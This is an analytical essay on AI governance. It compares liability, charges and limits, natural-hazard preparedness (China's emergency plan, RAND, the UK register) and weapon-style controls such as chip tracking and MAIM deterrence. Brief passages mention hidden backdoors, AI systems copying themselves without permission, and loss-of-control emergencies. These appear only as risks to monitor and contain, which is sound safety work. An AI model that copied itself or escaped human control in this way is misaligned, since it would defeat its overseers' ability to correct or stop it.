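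A regulator could require a fixed amount of care instead, but she does not know how dangerous each party is, so she must set one standard for everybody. In the example, that standard is $86, which is too strict for the safer half and too lax for the rest. Shavell found that liability alone still worked better than this standard when parties had $70,000 in assets and victims sued 65% of the time, but worse when parties had $60,000 and victims sued 50% of the time. Combining the two is usually best. When parties have $70,000 in assets, the regulator can lower the standard to $76, because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous parties exceed it. When liability is very weak, adding it to the standard has no benefit.

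Differences in knowledge can also favour regulation. If a regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate, and cannot easily explain it to them, a standard corrects their mistake and liability does not. A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), adds that liability has an advantage in administrative cost, because courts are needed only after an accident, whereas inspectors must be paid every year.

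Shavell thought that existing law roughly followed this logic. No regulator knows much about the tree in a particular back garden, and if it falls on the neighbour's garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, so the law leaves trees to liability. The law regulates carcinogens because the illness may appear decades later and have several possible causes, the harm may be spread too thinly for any one victim to bother suing, and the total may exceed the firm's assets.

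Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on its finances and the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20bn liability, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on figures from the first half of 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. A harm of several hundred billion dollars would be much harder to survive, even for the largest companies.

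Trout cites strong evidence from environmental hazards that judgment-proof firms take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help because it turns a rare loss into an annual premium. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in that remedy. But he concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He worries more about the race for market share and about overconfident founders.

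Trout takes a complication from the economist T. Randolph Beard. When a firm near bankruptcy spends money on care, it uses money that victims could otherwise have claimed. The firm therefore doesn't bear the full cost, and in theory it might even take too much care. This effect matters little when accidents are very unlikely, as catastrophes are.

The model fits the small end of the market very closely. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal help. They have little money, and their terms of service limit what they owe. Many of their customers came to them because they could not afford a lawyer, so those customers are badly placed to sue, which lowers *q*. Victims' difficulty in proving their case also lowers *q*. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which concerns companies that modify other firms' models, argues that plaintiffs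 may be unable to show carelessness or causation because they know so much less than developers about how the models work.

Lawsuits can also make a frontier developer pay for harm it could not have prevented. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball objects that plaintiffs pursue whoever has the most money, regardless of who is most to blame. If a company deployed Manus, a Chinese AI agent, and it caused harm, he thinks the easiest target would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. Shavell's model leaves out such cases because the party that pays in it is always the one that could have taken care.

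### A charge or a limit

A government can charge for each unit of a harmful activity or limit the number of units, instead of waiting for victims to sue. If it knows everybody's costs, either method can achieve the same result. At a charge of $40 a tonne, firms cut pollution until the next tonne would cost more than $40 to remove, and the government could have ordered the same cut directly.

The choice matters once the government can be wrong about costs. Suppose cutting pollution turns out to be dearer than expected. Under a charge, firms cut less than planned. Under a limit they cut exactly as much as planned, but at a higher price than the last few tonnes were worth. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which error is worse. Let *c* be how steeply the cost of removing one more tonne rises as firms remove more, and let *b* be how steeply the benefit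 of removing one more tonne falls. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about the cost of the next tonne. The advantage of a charge over a limit is then approximately

Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

A charge is better than a limit if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *b* is larger. The size of the error, σ², affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better.

In the extreme case where every tonne of pollution does $40 of damage, however many tonnes there are, a charge of $40 per tonne is right whatever it turns out to cost to cut pollution. At the other extreme, if a river becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution, the last tonne before that level matters far more than the others, and the government should set a limit just below it. Weitzman also mentions an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights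 would be efficient in the textbook sense, but people could die if too few aircraft came.

The case for a charge is stronger when a hazard comes from many independent sources, because those that can reduce it cheaply will make most of the reductions, and the government doesn't have to identify them.

A capability that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone misuses it calls for a limit. A charge looks more suitable for machine-written junk papers if each one does about as much harm as the last. But if scientists stop trusting a whole field once a tenth of its papers are junk, harm rises sharply at that threshold, and the pollution comparison supports a limit there too. Nobody has measured how these harms grow as AI use increases.

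Economists still argue about the rule even for greenhouse gases, where the data are good. It has long supported taxes over quotas there, but *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* challenges that conclusion because new technology has lasting effects on both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from the next tonne. Relying on fixed cost and damage slopes is no safer for AI, because AI changes so fast.

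Liability is also a kind of price, but Shavell notes that courts set damages after the harm has happened and can be measured. A government must set a charge before it knows how much harm the activity will do.

### What a regulator can see

Each of these rules depends on observation. A charge requires counting units, and a lawsuit requires tracing the harm to the person who caused it. The economist Keohane, writing on environmental policy, treats the stage at which to regulate as a separate choice, with stages running from inputs through emissions to damage. For AI, the corresponding stages are the making of a model, its use, and the total harm in the world.

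Monitoring a hazard at its source works when the sources are few and hard to hide, as with a handful of factories or data centres that a regulator can inspect. But inspection is informative only if the harm depends on what the makers build. The same AI model can write both love letters and fraudulent invoices, so inspecting it before release doesn't show which it will be used for.

Monitoring use helps with that problem. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask of it and block those who abuse it, though this somewhat reduces everyone's privacy. The company cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded.

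Sometimes people can measure only the total harm. Scientists can estimate how much plastic is in the sea, for example, without knowing who dropped it. Such measurements tend to come late and do little to help a victim work out whom to sue. Regulators can still use them to check whether a rule is working and as base rates for the next estimate of risk.

When a regulator cannot observe what she cares about, she can regulate a proxy for it. Weitzman gives the case of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. The seepage is nearly impossible to measure, but a regulator can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, considers permits based on a proxy such as a plant's maximum possible emissions, and warns that actual emissions could end up higher than under an ordinary rule. A limit on the computing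 power that goes into a model is likewise a proxy for what the model can do, and a developer who learns to use computing power more efficiently can build a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer recommend another approach for firms that differ greatly and whose results are hard to monitor. The regulator requires each firm to plan and run its own system for controlling risk, and then checks that system. A rule requiring AI developers to write and follow a safety plan would be of this type. The weakness of this approach, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, is that people disagree about what good management is.

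### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer could add a safeguard to its model for $100m a year (all figures here are invented). Suppose too that the developer faces strict liability, meaning it owes damages whether or not it was careless.

An official who compares AI to a weapon assumes a 1% chance each year of a single disaster that does $100bn of harm. The safeguard halves that chance, so expected harm falls from $1bn a year to $500m. Because the safeguard costs $100m, it easily satisfies the Hand rule. But the developer has only $10bn to lose, so the safeguard cuts its expected loss by 0.5% of $10bn, or $50m, and the developer will not spend $100m on it. The official concludes that liability is too weak and that the government must require the safeguard.

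An official who compares AI to pollution expects $1bn of small harms every year, which the safeguard also halves. Society again gains $500m. The developer could afford to pay for all of these harms, but only 5% of the victims sue, so the safeguard saves it $25m. A richer developer would have no more incentive to adopt it. If anyone could measure the harm, a charge equal to it would work, because the safeguard would then save the developer the full $500m.

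The official who thinks of a platform accepts the 1% chance of disaster but notices that the safeguard also blocks 3% of legitimate use. If that use is worth $20bn a year, the loss is $600m. The full cost of $700m exceeds the $500m gain, so the safeguard fails the Hand rule and nobody should install it.

The remaining official compares AI to earthquakes. She assumes that nothing can alter the source of the hazard and that there is nobody to sue, so she spends the $100m on hospitals and backup systems that cut the losses from a disaster by 20%. That saves 1% of $20bn, or $200m a year.

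| Comparison | Full annual cost | Society saves | Developer saves | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | $100m | $500m | $50m | Require the safeguard |
| Pollutant | $100m | $500m | $25m | Require it, or charge for the harm |
| Platform | $700m | $500m | Depends on who is liable | Leave it out |
| Natural hazard | $100m | $200m | Nothing | Pay for preparedness from public funds |

Changing one input at a time shows how much each conclusion depends on it.

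| Comparison | Input | Value in the example | Where the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Annual chance of disaster | 1% | Not worth requiring below 0.2%; liability is enough above 2% |
| Weapon | Developer's assets | $10bn | Liability is enough above $20bn |
| Pollutant | Share of victims who sue | 5% | Liability is enough above 20% |
| Pollutant | Annual harm | $1bn | Not worth preventing below $200m; liability is enough above $4bn |
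| Platform | Legitimate use blocked | 3% | Worth installing below 2% |
| Platform | Annual chance of disaster | 1% | Worth installing above 1.4% |
| Natural hazard | Share of losses prevented | 20% | Not worth paying for below 10% |
| Natural hazard | Annual chance of disaster | 1% | Not worth paying for below 0.5% |

In the weapon case, the conclusion about precaution is fairly robust, because the safeguard would still be worth having if the chance of disaster were only a quarter of the assumed figure. The case against relying on liability is less secure, because a developer with more than $20bn would buy the safeguard without being required to. Trout estimates that insurers would cover at most $20bn. Compulsory insurance for that amount would barely make the safeguard worth buying, and only if the insurer noticed the safeguard and cut the premium by the full $100m.

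The liability rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, so installing the safeguard frees it from damages. It then saves 1% of $10bn, or $100m, which equals the cost of the safeguard. The polluter would save $50m, which is still too little to justify installing one. Both figures assume that victims can prove carelessness, which may be optimistic.

In the pollutant case, the share of victims who sue matters most, and monitoring can change it. If better records allowed a fifth of the victims to trace their losses to the developer, the threat of lawsuits would be strong enough. Society would benefit overall as long as those records cost less than $400m a year.

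The platform result is the one most easily reversed. If an engineer reduced the share of legitimate use blocked from 3% to 1%, an annual loss of $200m would become a gain of $200m. So the officials who think of weapons and those who think of platforms may be disagreeing about how good a filter is, which they could test. If instead they have no idea how likely disaster is, Gardiner's principle does not settle the matter, because they would first have to agree on whether $700m a year is a small amount to give up.

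The earthquake comparison has a different flaw, which is that an official who thinks only of earthquakes would pay for the hospitals and overlook the safeguard, whose net benefit is four times as large. Preparedness passes the Hand rule on its own. But if the developer also installs the safeguard, and it blocks no legitimate use, disasters become half as likely and preparedness saves only $100m, which is what it costs.

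## AI compared with a natural hazard

An official who compares AI to an earthquake funds hospitals and leaves AI developers unregulated. That approach is right for real earthquakes, because nobody can stop a fault from slipping. Disaster planners instead work on what the earthquake will hit, how much warning people get and how quickly help arrives.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so planners can reduce it without changing the hazard. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a thousand houses worth £200,000 each, and a flooded house loses a quarter of its value. The hazard is the 1% chance of a flood, the exposure is £200m of housing and the vulnerability is 25%, so the expected loss is £500,000 a year. The town cannot change the rain, but it could cut the expected loss to £250,000 a year either by moving half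 the houses uphill or by installing barriers that halve the damage to each house.

According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and the figure could reach 8 million by 2050. Many occupants cannot afford flood barriers, and tenants may have no right to install them. Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) gives the example of a person who is vulnerable in a long power cut but not in another kind of emergency.

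A more detailed version of the model has four places to intervene. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with solar storms, which can wreck electricity grids, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who criticised estimates of extinction risk.) Society could remove the danger by giving up electricity, which would be far too expensive. It could harden the grid, or switch it off when a storm is coming. It could keep spare transformers, which take a long time to make. It could also stockpile food and pay for repair crews.

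The same reasoning applies to an AI model that helps criminals break into hospital computers. The hazard is the chance of such an attack, the exposure is the number of hospitals it could reach, and the vulnerability is how much patients suffer when the computers go down. A health ministry with no power over the model can still keep critical machines off the internet and make staff practise working on paper.

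In early 2026, Chinese regulators reduced exposure to an AI agent without changing the agent itself. OpenClaw, which acts on a user's computer with little supervision, had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or production data. According to Zhang and colleagues, regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies.

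Comparing AI to a natural hazard also changes who is expected to pay for the damage. Earthquake victims have nobody to sue, so governments provide relief or organise insurance pools. In 1945, New Zealand set up a public fund for earthquake and war damage, financed by a levy on fire insurance. A similar fund for AI could pay victims promptly even if nobody could identify the attacker or the developer couldn't pay damages.

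### China's plan and its four phases

China has probably applied this model to AI more explicitly than any other country. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 covers what Chinascope translates as "sudden incidents", unexpected events that cause or may cause serious social harm and require emergency measures. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the plan has two separate four-level scales, one for alerts before an event and one for the response afterwards. Separate scales are useful because a typhoon can justify a high alert and then turn out to sea.

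For AI, the plan itself provides only for monitoring. At a Politburo session that April, President Xi Jinping went further and called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The details are in the four-phase guide for providers of generative AI, which the standards committee TC260 drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents, including model tampering, hidden backdoors and AI-generated cyberattacks, into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide is not binding on providers.

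Its first phase is prevention and preparedness, in which a provider should invest in protection and plan its response before anything goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go further and require a frontier safety policy. Under this policy, a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model crosses a given threshold. They also want companies to share information about threats and have a direct channel to the authorities.

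During monitoring and early warning, the provider should monitor its service continuously, and the guide recommends automated, real-time checks on what users enter and what the model produces. Zhang and colleagues would add regular tests for dangerous capabilities, including studies of how much a model helps people compared with tools they already have. They would also have data-centre operators look for AI systems copying themselves without permission.

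Response and rescue begins once an emergency is under way. The provider should act quickly to contain it, most obviously by restricting or withdrawing the model. Google did this on a small scale in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people after finding a fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a loss-of-control emergency, data-centre operators could also cut off the hardware the AI needs to spread.

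In the last phase, recovery and reconstruction, the provider should assess how well it responded. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for failures without blaming individuals, and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. After an earthquake, reconstruction means new houses and money for people who lost their homes. Zhang and colleagues' proposals for this phase focus on learning lessons and don't include compensation.

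### Fire codes and fire escapes

Zhang and colleagues spend most of their effort on the first two phases. By analogy with fire, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes, which they describe as preventing fires, than in fire escapes, which limit the losses once a fire has started. (Fire-resistant walls mostly slow a fire's spread, so the analogy is a little loose.)

Fire is a good choice of comparison because people start fires. A city can ban faulty wiring, inspect kitchens and prosecute arsonists, as well as build fire escapes. "Prevention" in an earthquake plan means preventing the harm, since nobody can prevent the earthquake. In a plan for AI it can also mean preventing the event, which is the aim of a frontier safety policy. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the State Council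 also wants to shift disaster policy in general towards "pre-emptive prevention".

Zhang and colleagues do use an earthquake comparison for monitoring, likening tests of a model's capabilities to the seismic network that provides China's earthquake warnings. The tests can allow more time to respond. An earthquake warning usually goes out after the fault has slipped and gives people seconds to take cover, while a developer that finds a dangerous capability before release still has time to add safeguards or withhold the model.

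Capability tests are worse than seismographs in another respect, because the developer often runs the tests itself and may lose money if its model crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can lead to underreporting, and that capability tests are less useful against dangers nobody has foreseen. A company can also change its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Unlike an earthquake network, an early-warning system for AI therefore needs outside inspectors and rules that developers cannot rewrite.

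### RAND's 2024 assessment

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six threats to civilisation: AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, sudden climate change and nuclear war. The resulting RAND report, by Willis and colleagues, is still a useful example of what happens when analysts try to put AI and natural hazards into one framework, though its account of AI is now two years old.

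They had good figures for some of the threats. An asteroid about 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, strikes Earth about once every 100,000 years. The largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They described the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain and gave no figure.

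They chose not to build the assessment around probabilities, for two reasons. First, evidence was lacking because AI is entirely new, and they doubted that even a careful survey of experts would produce estimates worth much confidence. Second, the six threats arise in such different ways that a ranking by probability would hide more than it showed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each threat: how it might unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. This method shows where people could intervene in a chain of events and which links in the chain nobody understands.

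The comparison is less useful for setting a budget. A list of possible interventions does not show whether to spend $10m or $10bn on one of them. Even a break-even probability helps only if officials can judge whether the risk from AI is above or below it.

The RAND table of possible measures shows how much AI differs from a natural hazard. For supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues knew of no credible way to make an eruption less likely, and their realistic options were warnings, evacuation and recovery. For AI, they listed mostly preventive measures: building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols existed, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to roll systems back. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

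That seems too pessimistic, given their own findings. They concluded that AI could make pandemics and other existing threats worse, and for pandemics they recommended developing treatments and vaccines faster. Those would help just as much if a terrorist had used AI to design the pathogen. "Not applicable" is easier to defend for an AI system that has escaped human control, since nobody knows what recovery would involve.

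### AI in the UK's risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to its accompanying guide. Officials score each for likelihood and impact using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that is still plausible. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, gets the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

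These scores are for acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, which happen at a particular time and call for an emergency response. The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) uses a different method to assess 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and pollution. The British system for emergencies therefore includes AI, but groups it with slow-moving harms rather than with earthquakes.

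The two systems are connected because every department responsible for an acute risk has to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. For instance, AI can speed up cyberattacks and make them easier to launch, which affects the scores for attacks on water or power. The 2026 edition also has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.

Loss of control fits this arrangement poorly, because it might happen as suddenly as a flood. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include it. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, did not say, but replied that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. People who understand AI therefore maintain the entry, but the businesses, charities and local planners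 who use the national register may prepare for AI only as something that makes other emergencies worse.

### What a long record can rule out

The natural-hazard comparison also affects estimates of probability. Humans have always lived with earthquakes, volcanoes and asteroids, so it is possible to put an upper limit on how dangerous those hazards are.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated such a limit. If the risk of extinction is constant at *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

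*e*^(−*μt*)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too, though this is less certain.

The calculation does not require a list of hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered. Because only survivors can do the calculation, the long record may reflect luck rather than low risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, the few survivors who developed science would most likely have done so early, and so would have a short record. In their simplest model, allowing for this survivorship bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two. The bias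 becomes serious only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop, which they find implausible. Fossil records of other mammals and of earlier human species are also consistent with the limit.

The first three rows of the table are theirs. The last two apply the same formula to AI.

| Record without extinction | Length in years | Annual risk that would leave a 10% chance of surviving so long |
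|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 |
| AI research since 1956 | 70 | 1 in 31 |
| Chatbots since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 1 in 2.3 |

The annual risk from AI is almost certainly far below 1 in 2.3, but the row shows that a four-year record is too short to rule out a risk that high. Even the 70-year figure is too generous, because it treats the programs of 1956 as the same hazard as today's models.

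Even a longer record would not be enough if the risk were rising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they warn against dismissing new dangers such as artificial general intelligence. Their example is nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. Anyone who likens AI to an asteroid may therefore assume a very low base rate based on evidence that does not exist for AI.

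Rapid change is a problem for preparedness too. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals doubles every year. If a programme halved the hospitals' vulnerability, the risk would be back to its original level a year later, whereas a sea wall usually lasts for decades.

### The people who create the hazard

The most obvious difference between AI and an earthquake is that developers decide to build AI, though disaster researchers would object to part of this contrast. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, an article that considers AI together with supervolcanoes, pandemics and solar flares, argues that "Acts of God" is a misleading name for disasters because they depend on what people do or fail to do beforehand. A mayor who allows flimsy flats on a fault line is partly responsible for the deaths when the flats collapse.

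A mayor preparing for a natural hazard is responsible only for exposure and vulnerability, while an AI developer can influence the hazard itself and profits from the activity that creates it. If the public pays for all the hospitals, backups and relief, the developer gets something like free insurance and saves nothing by installing a safeguard.

Householders pay for New Zealand's earthquake fund through a levy. For AI, a levy on developers would be fairer, but a flat levy would not reward care, since a careless firm would pay the same as a careful one. A levy that fell when a developer made its model safer would reward care, but someone would have to assess how safe each model was. A scheme modelled on the earthquake fund would then be very like ordinary safety regulation.

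The comparison fits when regulators cannot control the source of the hazard. A government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it may have no practical power over a foreign developer. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so preparing for a new model, as they would for a storm, may be the main thing they can do alone.

### Preparing for harm from any cause

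Supporters of preparedness can accept most of these objections and still argue that it helps no matter who is to blame. The UK guide makes this argument for emergencies in general. Since nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, "regardless of their cause". A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off after a cyberattack, a faulty update, a solar storm or a malfunctioning AI agent. Some AI researchers call this approach societal adaptation.

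Covid-19 showed the risk of preparing for one specific cause. British planners had based their worst-case pandemic on influenza, but Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus. According to the Cabinet Office, their plans now cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, similarly thinks that disaster experts pay too much attention to familiar hazards such as earthquakes and typhoons, and too little to unfamiliar ones. Willis and colleagues favour measures that work against several threats. Civil defence might help with nearly all of the six threats they consider, while a system for deflecting asteroids would help with only one.

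The argument for preparedness is strong for officials who cannot agree about AI. If a hospital's backup system is worth having for other reasons, they don't need to settle how likely the danger is, or whether it comes from criminals, software faults or loss of control. Preparedness also protects people from models that domestic law cannot regulate.

The natural-hazard approach has weaknesses that matter more for AI than for earthquakes. Attackers look for unprotected targets, and AI can help them search, whereas the location of an earthquake doesn't depend on which buildings are weak. The British register already allows for this difference by assessing the likelihood of malicious acts over two years, rather than the five used for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats change much faster.

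Disaster relief also depends on help from places the disaster did not reach, but a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of organisations in every region at once. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists self-propagation, technological origins and the ability to "bypass established response and recovery capacity" among the characteristics of hazards that can escalate. An AI system outside human control could have all three. It might also interfere with the computers and phones that rescuers rely on.

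The costs of preparing can also fall on those least able to meet them. Just as the tenants most at risk from floods may be unable to fit barriers, the hospitals that would suffer most from an AI-assisted attack may have the least money for backups. Public funding can correct this, and a tax on developers could pay for it. But no funding would make recovery from human extinction possible, so the case for acting at the source to prevent that outcome does not depend on how well society has prepared.

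## AI compared with an engineered weapon

An official who compares AI to a bomb wants to stop the danger at its source. The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging, since fewer than a dozen states have ever built them and no terrorist group has.

Nuclear weapons can be controlled largely because of the physics involved. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that spies and satellites can usually find. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. A government can therefore stop most would-be builders by withholding the material, a strategy that policy writers call input control. It can also license the few organisations allowed to handle the material and send inspectors to check on them.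 Secrecy helps too, because a stolen design could save a rival years of work. The threat of a lawsuit achieves little, because no builder could pay for a destroyed city. Once a hostile state has the bomb, other states can only rely on deterrence, the threat of a response so severe that the state never uses its weapon.

Each of these rules needs its own supporting fact. For example, controls on chips would do little if thousands of firms could soon build dangerous AI, however many people that AI might kill.

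### Chips in place of uranium

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so proposals to control inputs focus on chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reported that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the whole supply chain.

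Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain how governments could use this bottleneck by tracking shipments and inventories of high-end chips, looking for smuggling and requiring firmware that reveals a chip's location. The main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments already do with fissile material.

Two differences weaken the parallel between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a thief can copy a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) but cannot copy a bomb. Hatz notes that supporters of chip controls acknowledge both problems. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want the weights secured, and want AI companies to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. Chip controls can delay a hostile group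 from training a dangerous model, but they help much less once somebody has published one.

### A club with inspectors

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named his proposal after "Atoms for Peace", the December 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out America's nuclear policy to the United Nations. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and denying chips and cloud computing to states that might undercut the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its hardware.

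These rules would not cover most AI development. Models without dangerous capabilities would be left to each member's own law, and governments would find frontier developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. An international body would set standards, and members would write them into domestic law. Visiting experts, reviews by other members and ordinary intelligence work would show who was complying.

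The benefits are hard to design because they must be generous enough to attract members, but O'Keefe warns that a state could collect chips or model weights and then leave with them. Something like this happened with Atoms for Peace. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. Access to a model over the internet would be safer to share because the supplier could switch it off, but that might also make recipients reluctant to depend on it.

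Other proposals draw on the inspection work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Three leaders of OpenAI proposed a similar body for AI in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General has suggested one too. Hatz found that scholars often discuss the IAEA and that most stress its limits. It has struggled to enforce its rules, and its experience is in measuring materials, which change much more slowly than software. An AI agency would probably do better counting chips and checking large training runs than judging a model's capabilities from its code.

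### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that treaties will restrain the great powers, and rely on deterrence instead. They expect a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that won the race would have its rivals at its mercy, and a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

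Sabotage could escalate from spying to tampering with a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

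The parallel with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A state that weighs up a secret project will go ahead if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*

where *q* is the chance that a rival stops the project in time, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost of being stopped. If *q* is 80%, the state goes ahead whenever success is worth more than four times what it stands to lose. A state that starts a nuclear war stands to lose its own cities. A state whose training run fails may lose some equipment and a few months, and can try again. MAIM therefore needs either a very high chance of detection or a threat of something much worse than sabotage, and the second option brings back the danger of war.

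Not everyone who accepts the weapon comparison wants this standoff. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar case in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, arguing that private companies could not withstand the espionage they would face. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to finish. They and Aschenbrenner disagree partly about which period of nuclear history matters. His plan resembles the American position in 1942, when the US was building a bomb nobody else had, while MAIM resembles the 1960s, when both superpowers could destroy each other.

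The Manhattan Project also offers a standard for acceptable risk. Before the first test, some of its scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate of extinction risk from AGI, 1 in 10,000, is more than thirty times Compton's limit.

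### What Hatz found in 43 works

Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web to find out how scholars use the nuclear comparison. She looked for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out any that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to military AI.

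She sorted the 43 that remained by the problem they address:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology;
- security strategy among rival states;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country.

The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because a lead protected by secrecy would leave them little time for it. Another study combined an arms-race model with a model of commercial innovation and found that spending more on safety could increase total risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Work on domestic regulation is more optimistic. One proposal adapts a rule from reactor safety to require developers to show that certain risks stay below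 a set limit before they proceed.

Hatz's central finding is that many of these uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry. Failed nuclear policies show what to avoid, and policies that worked for uranium but would fail for software are also instructive. The radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical plans now. She argues that critics who reject the comparison because the technologies differ overlook these uses.

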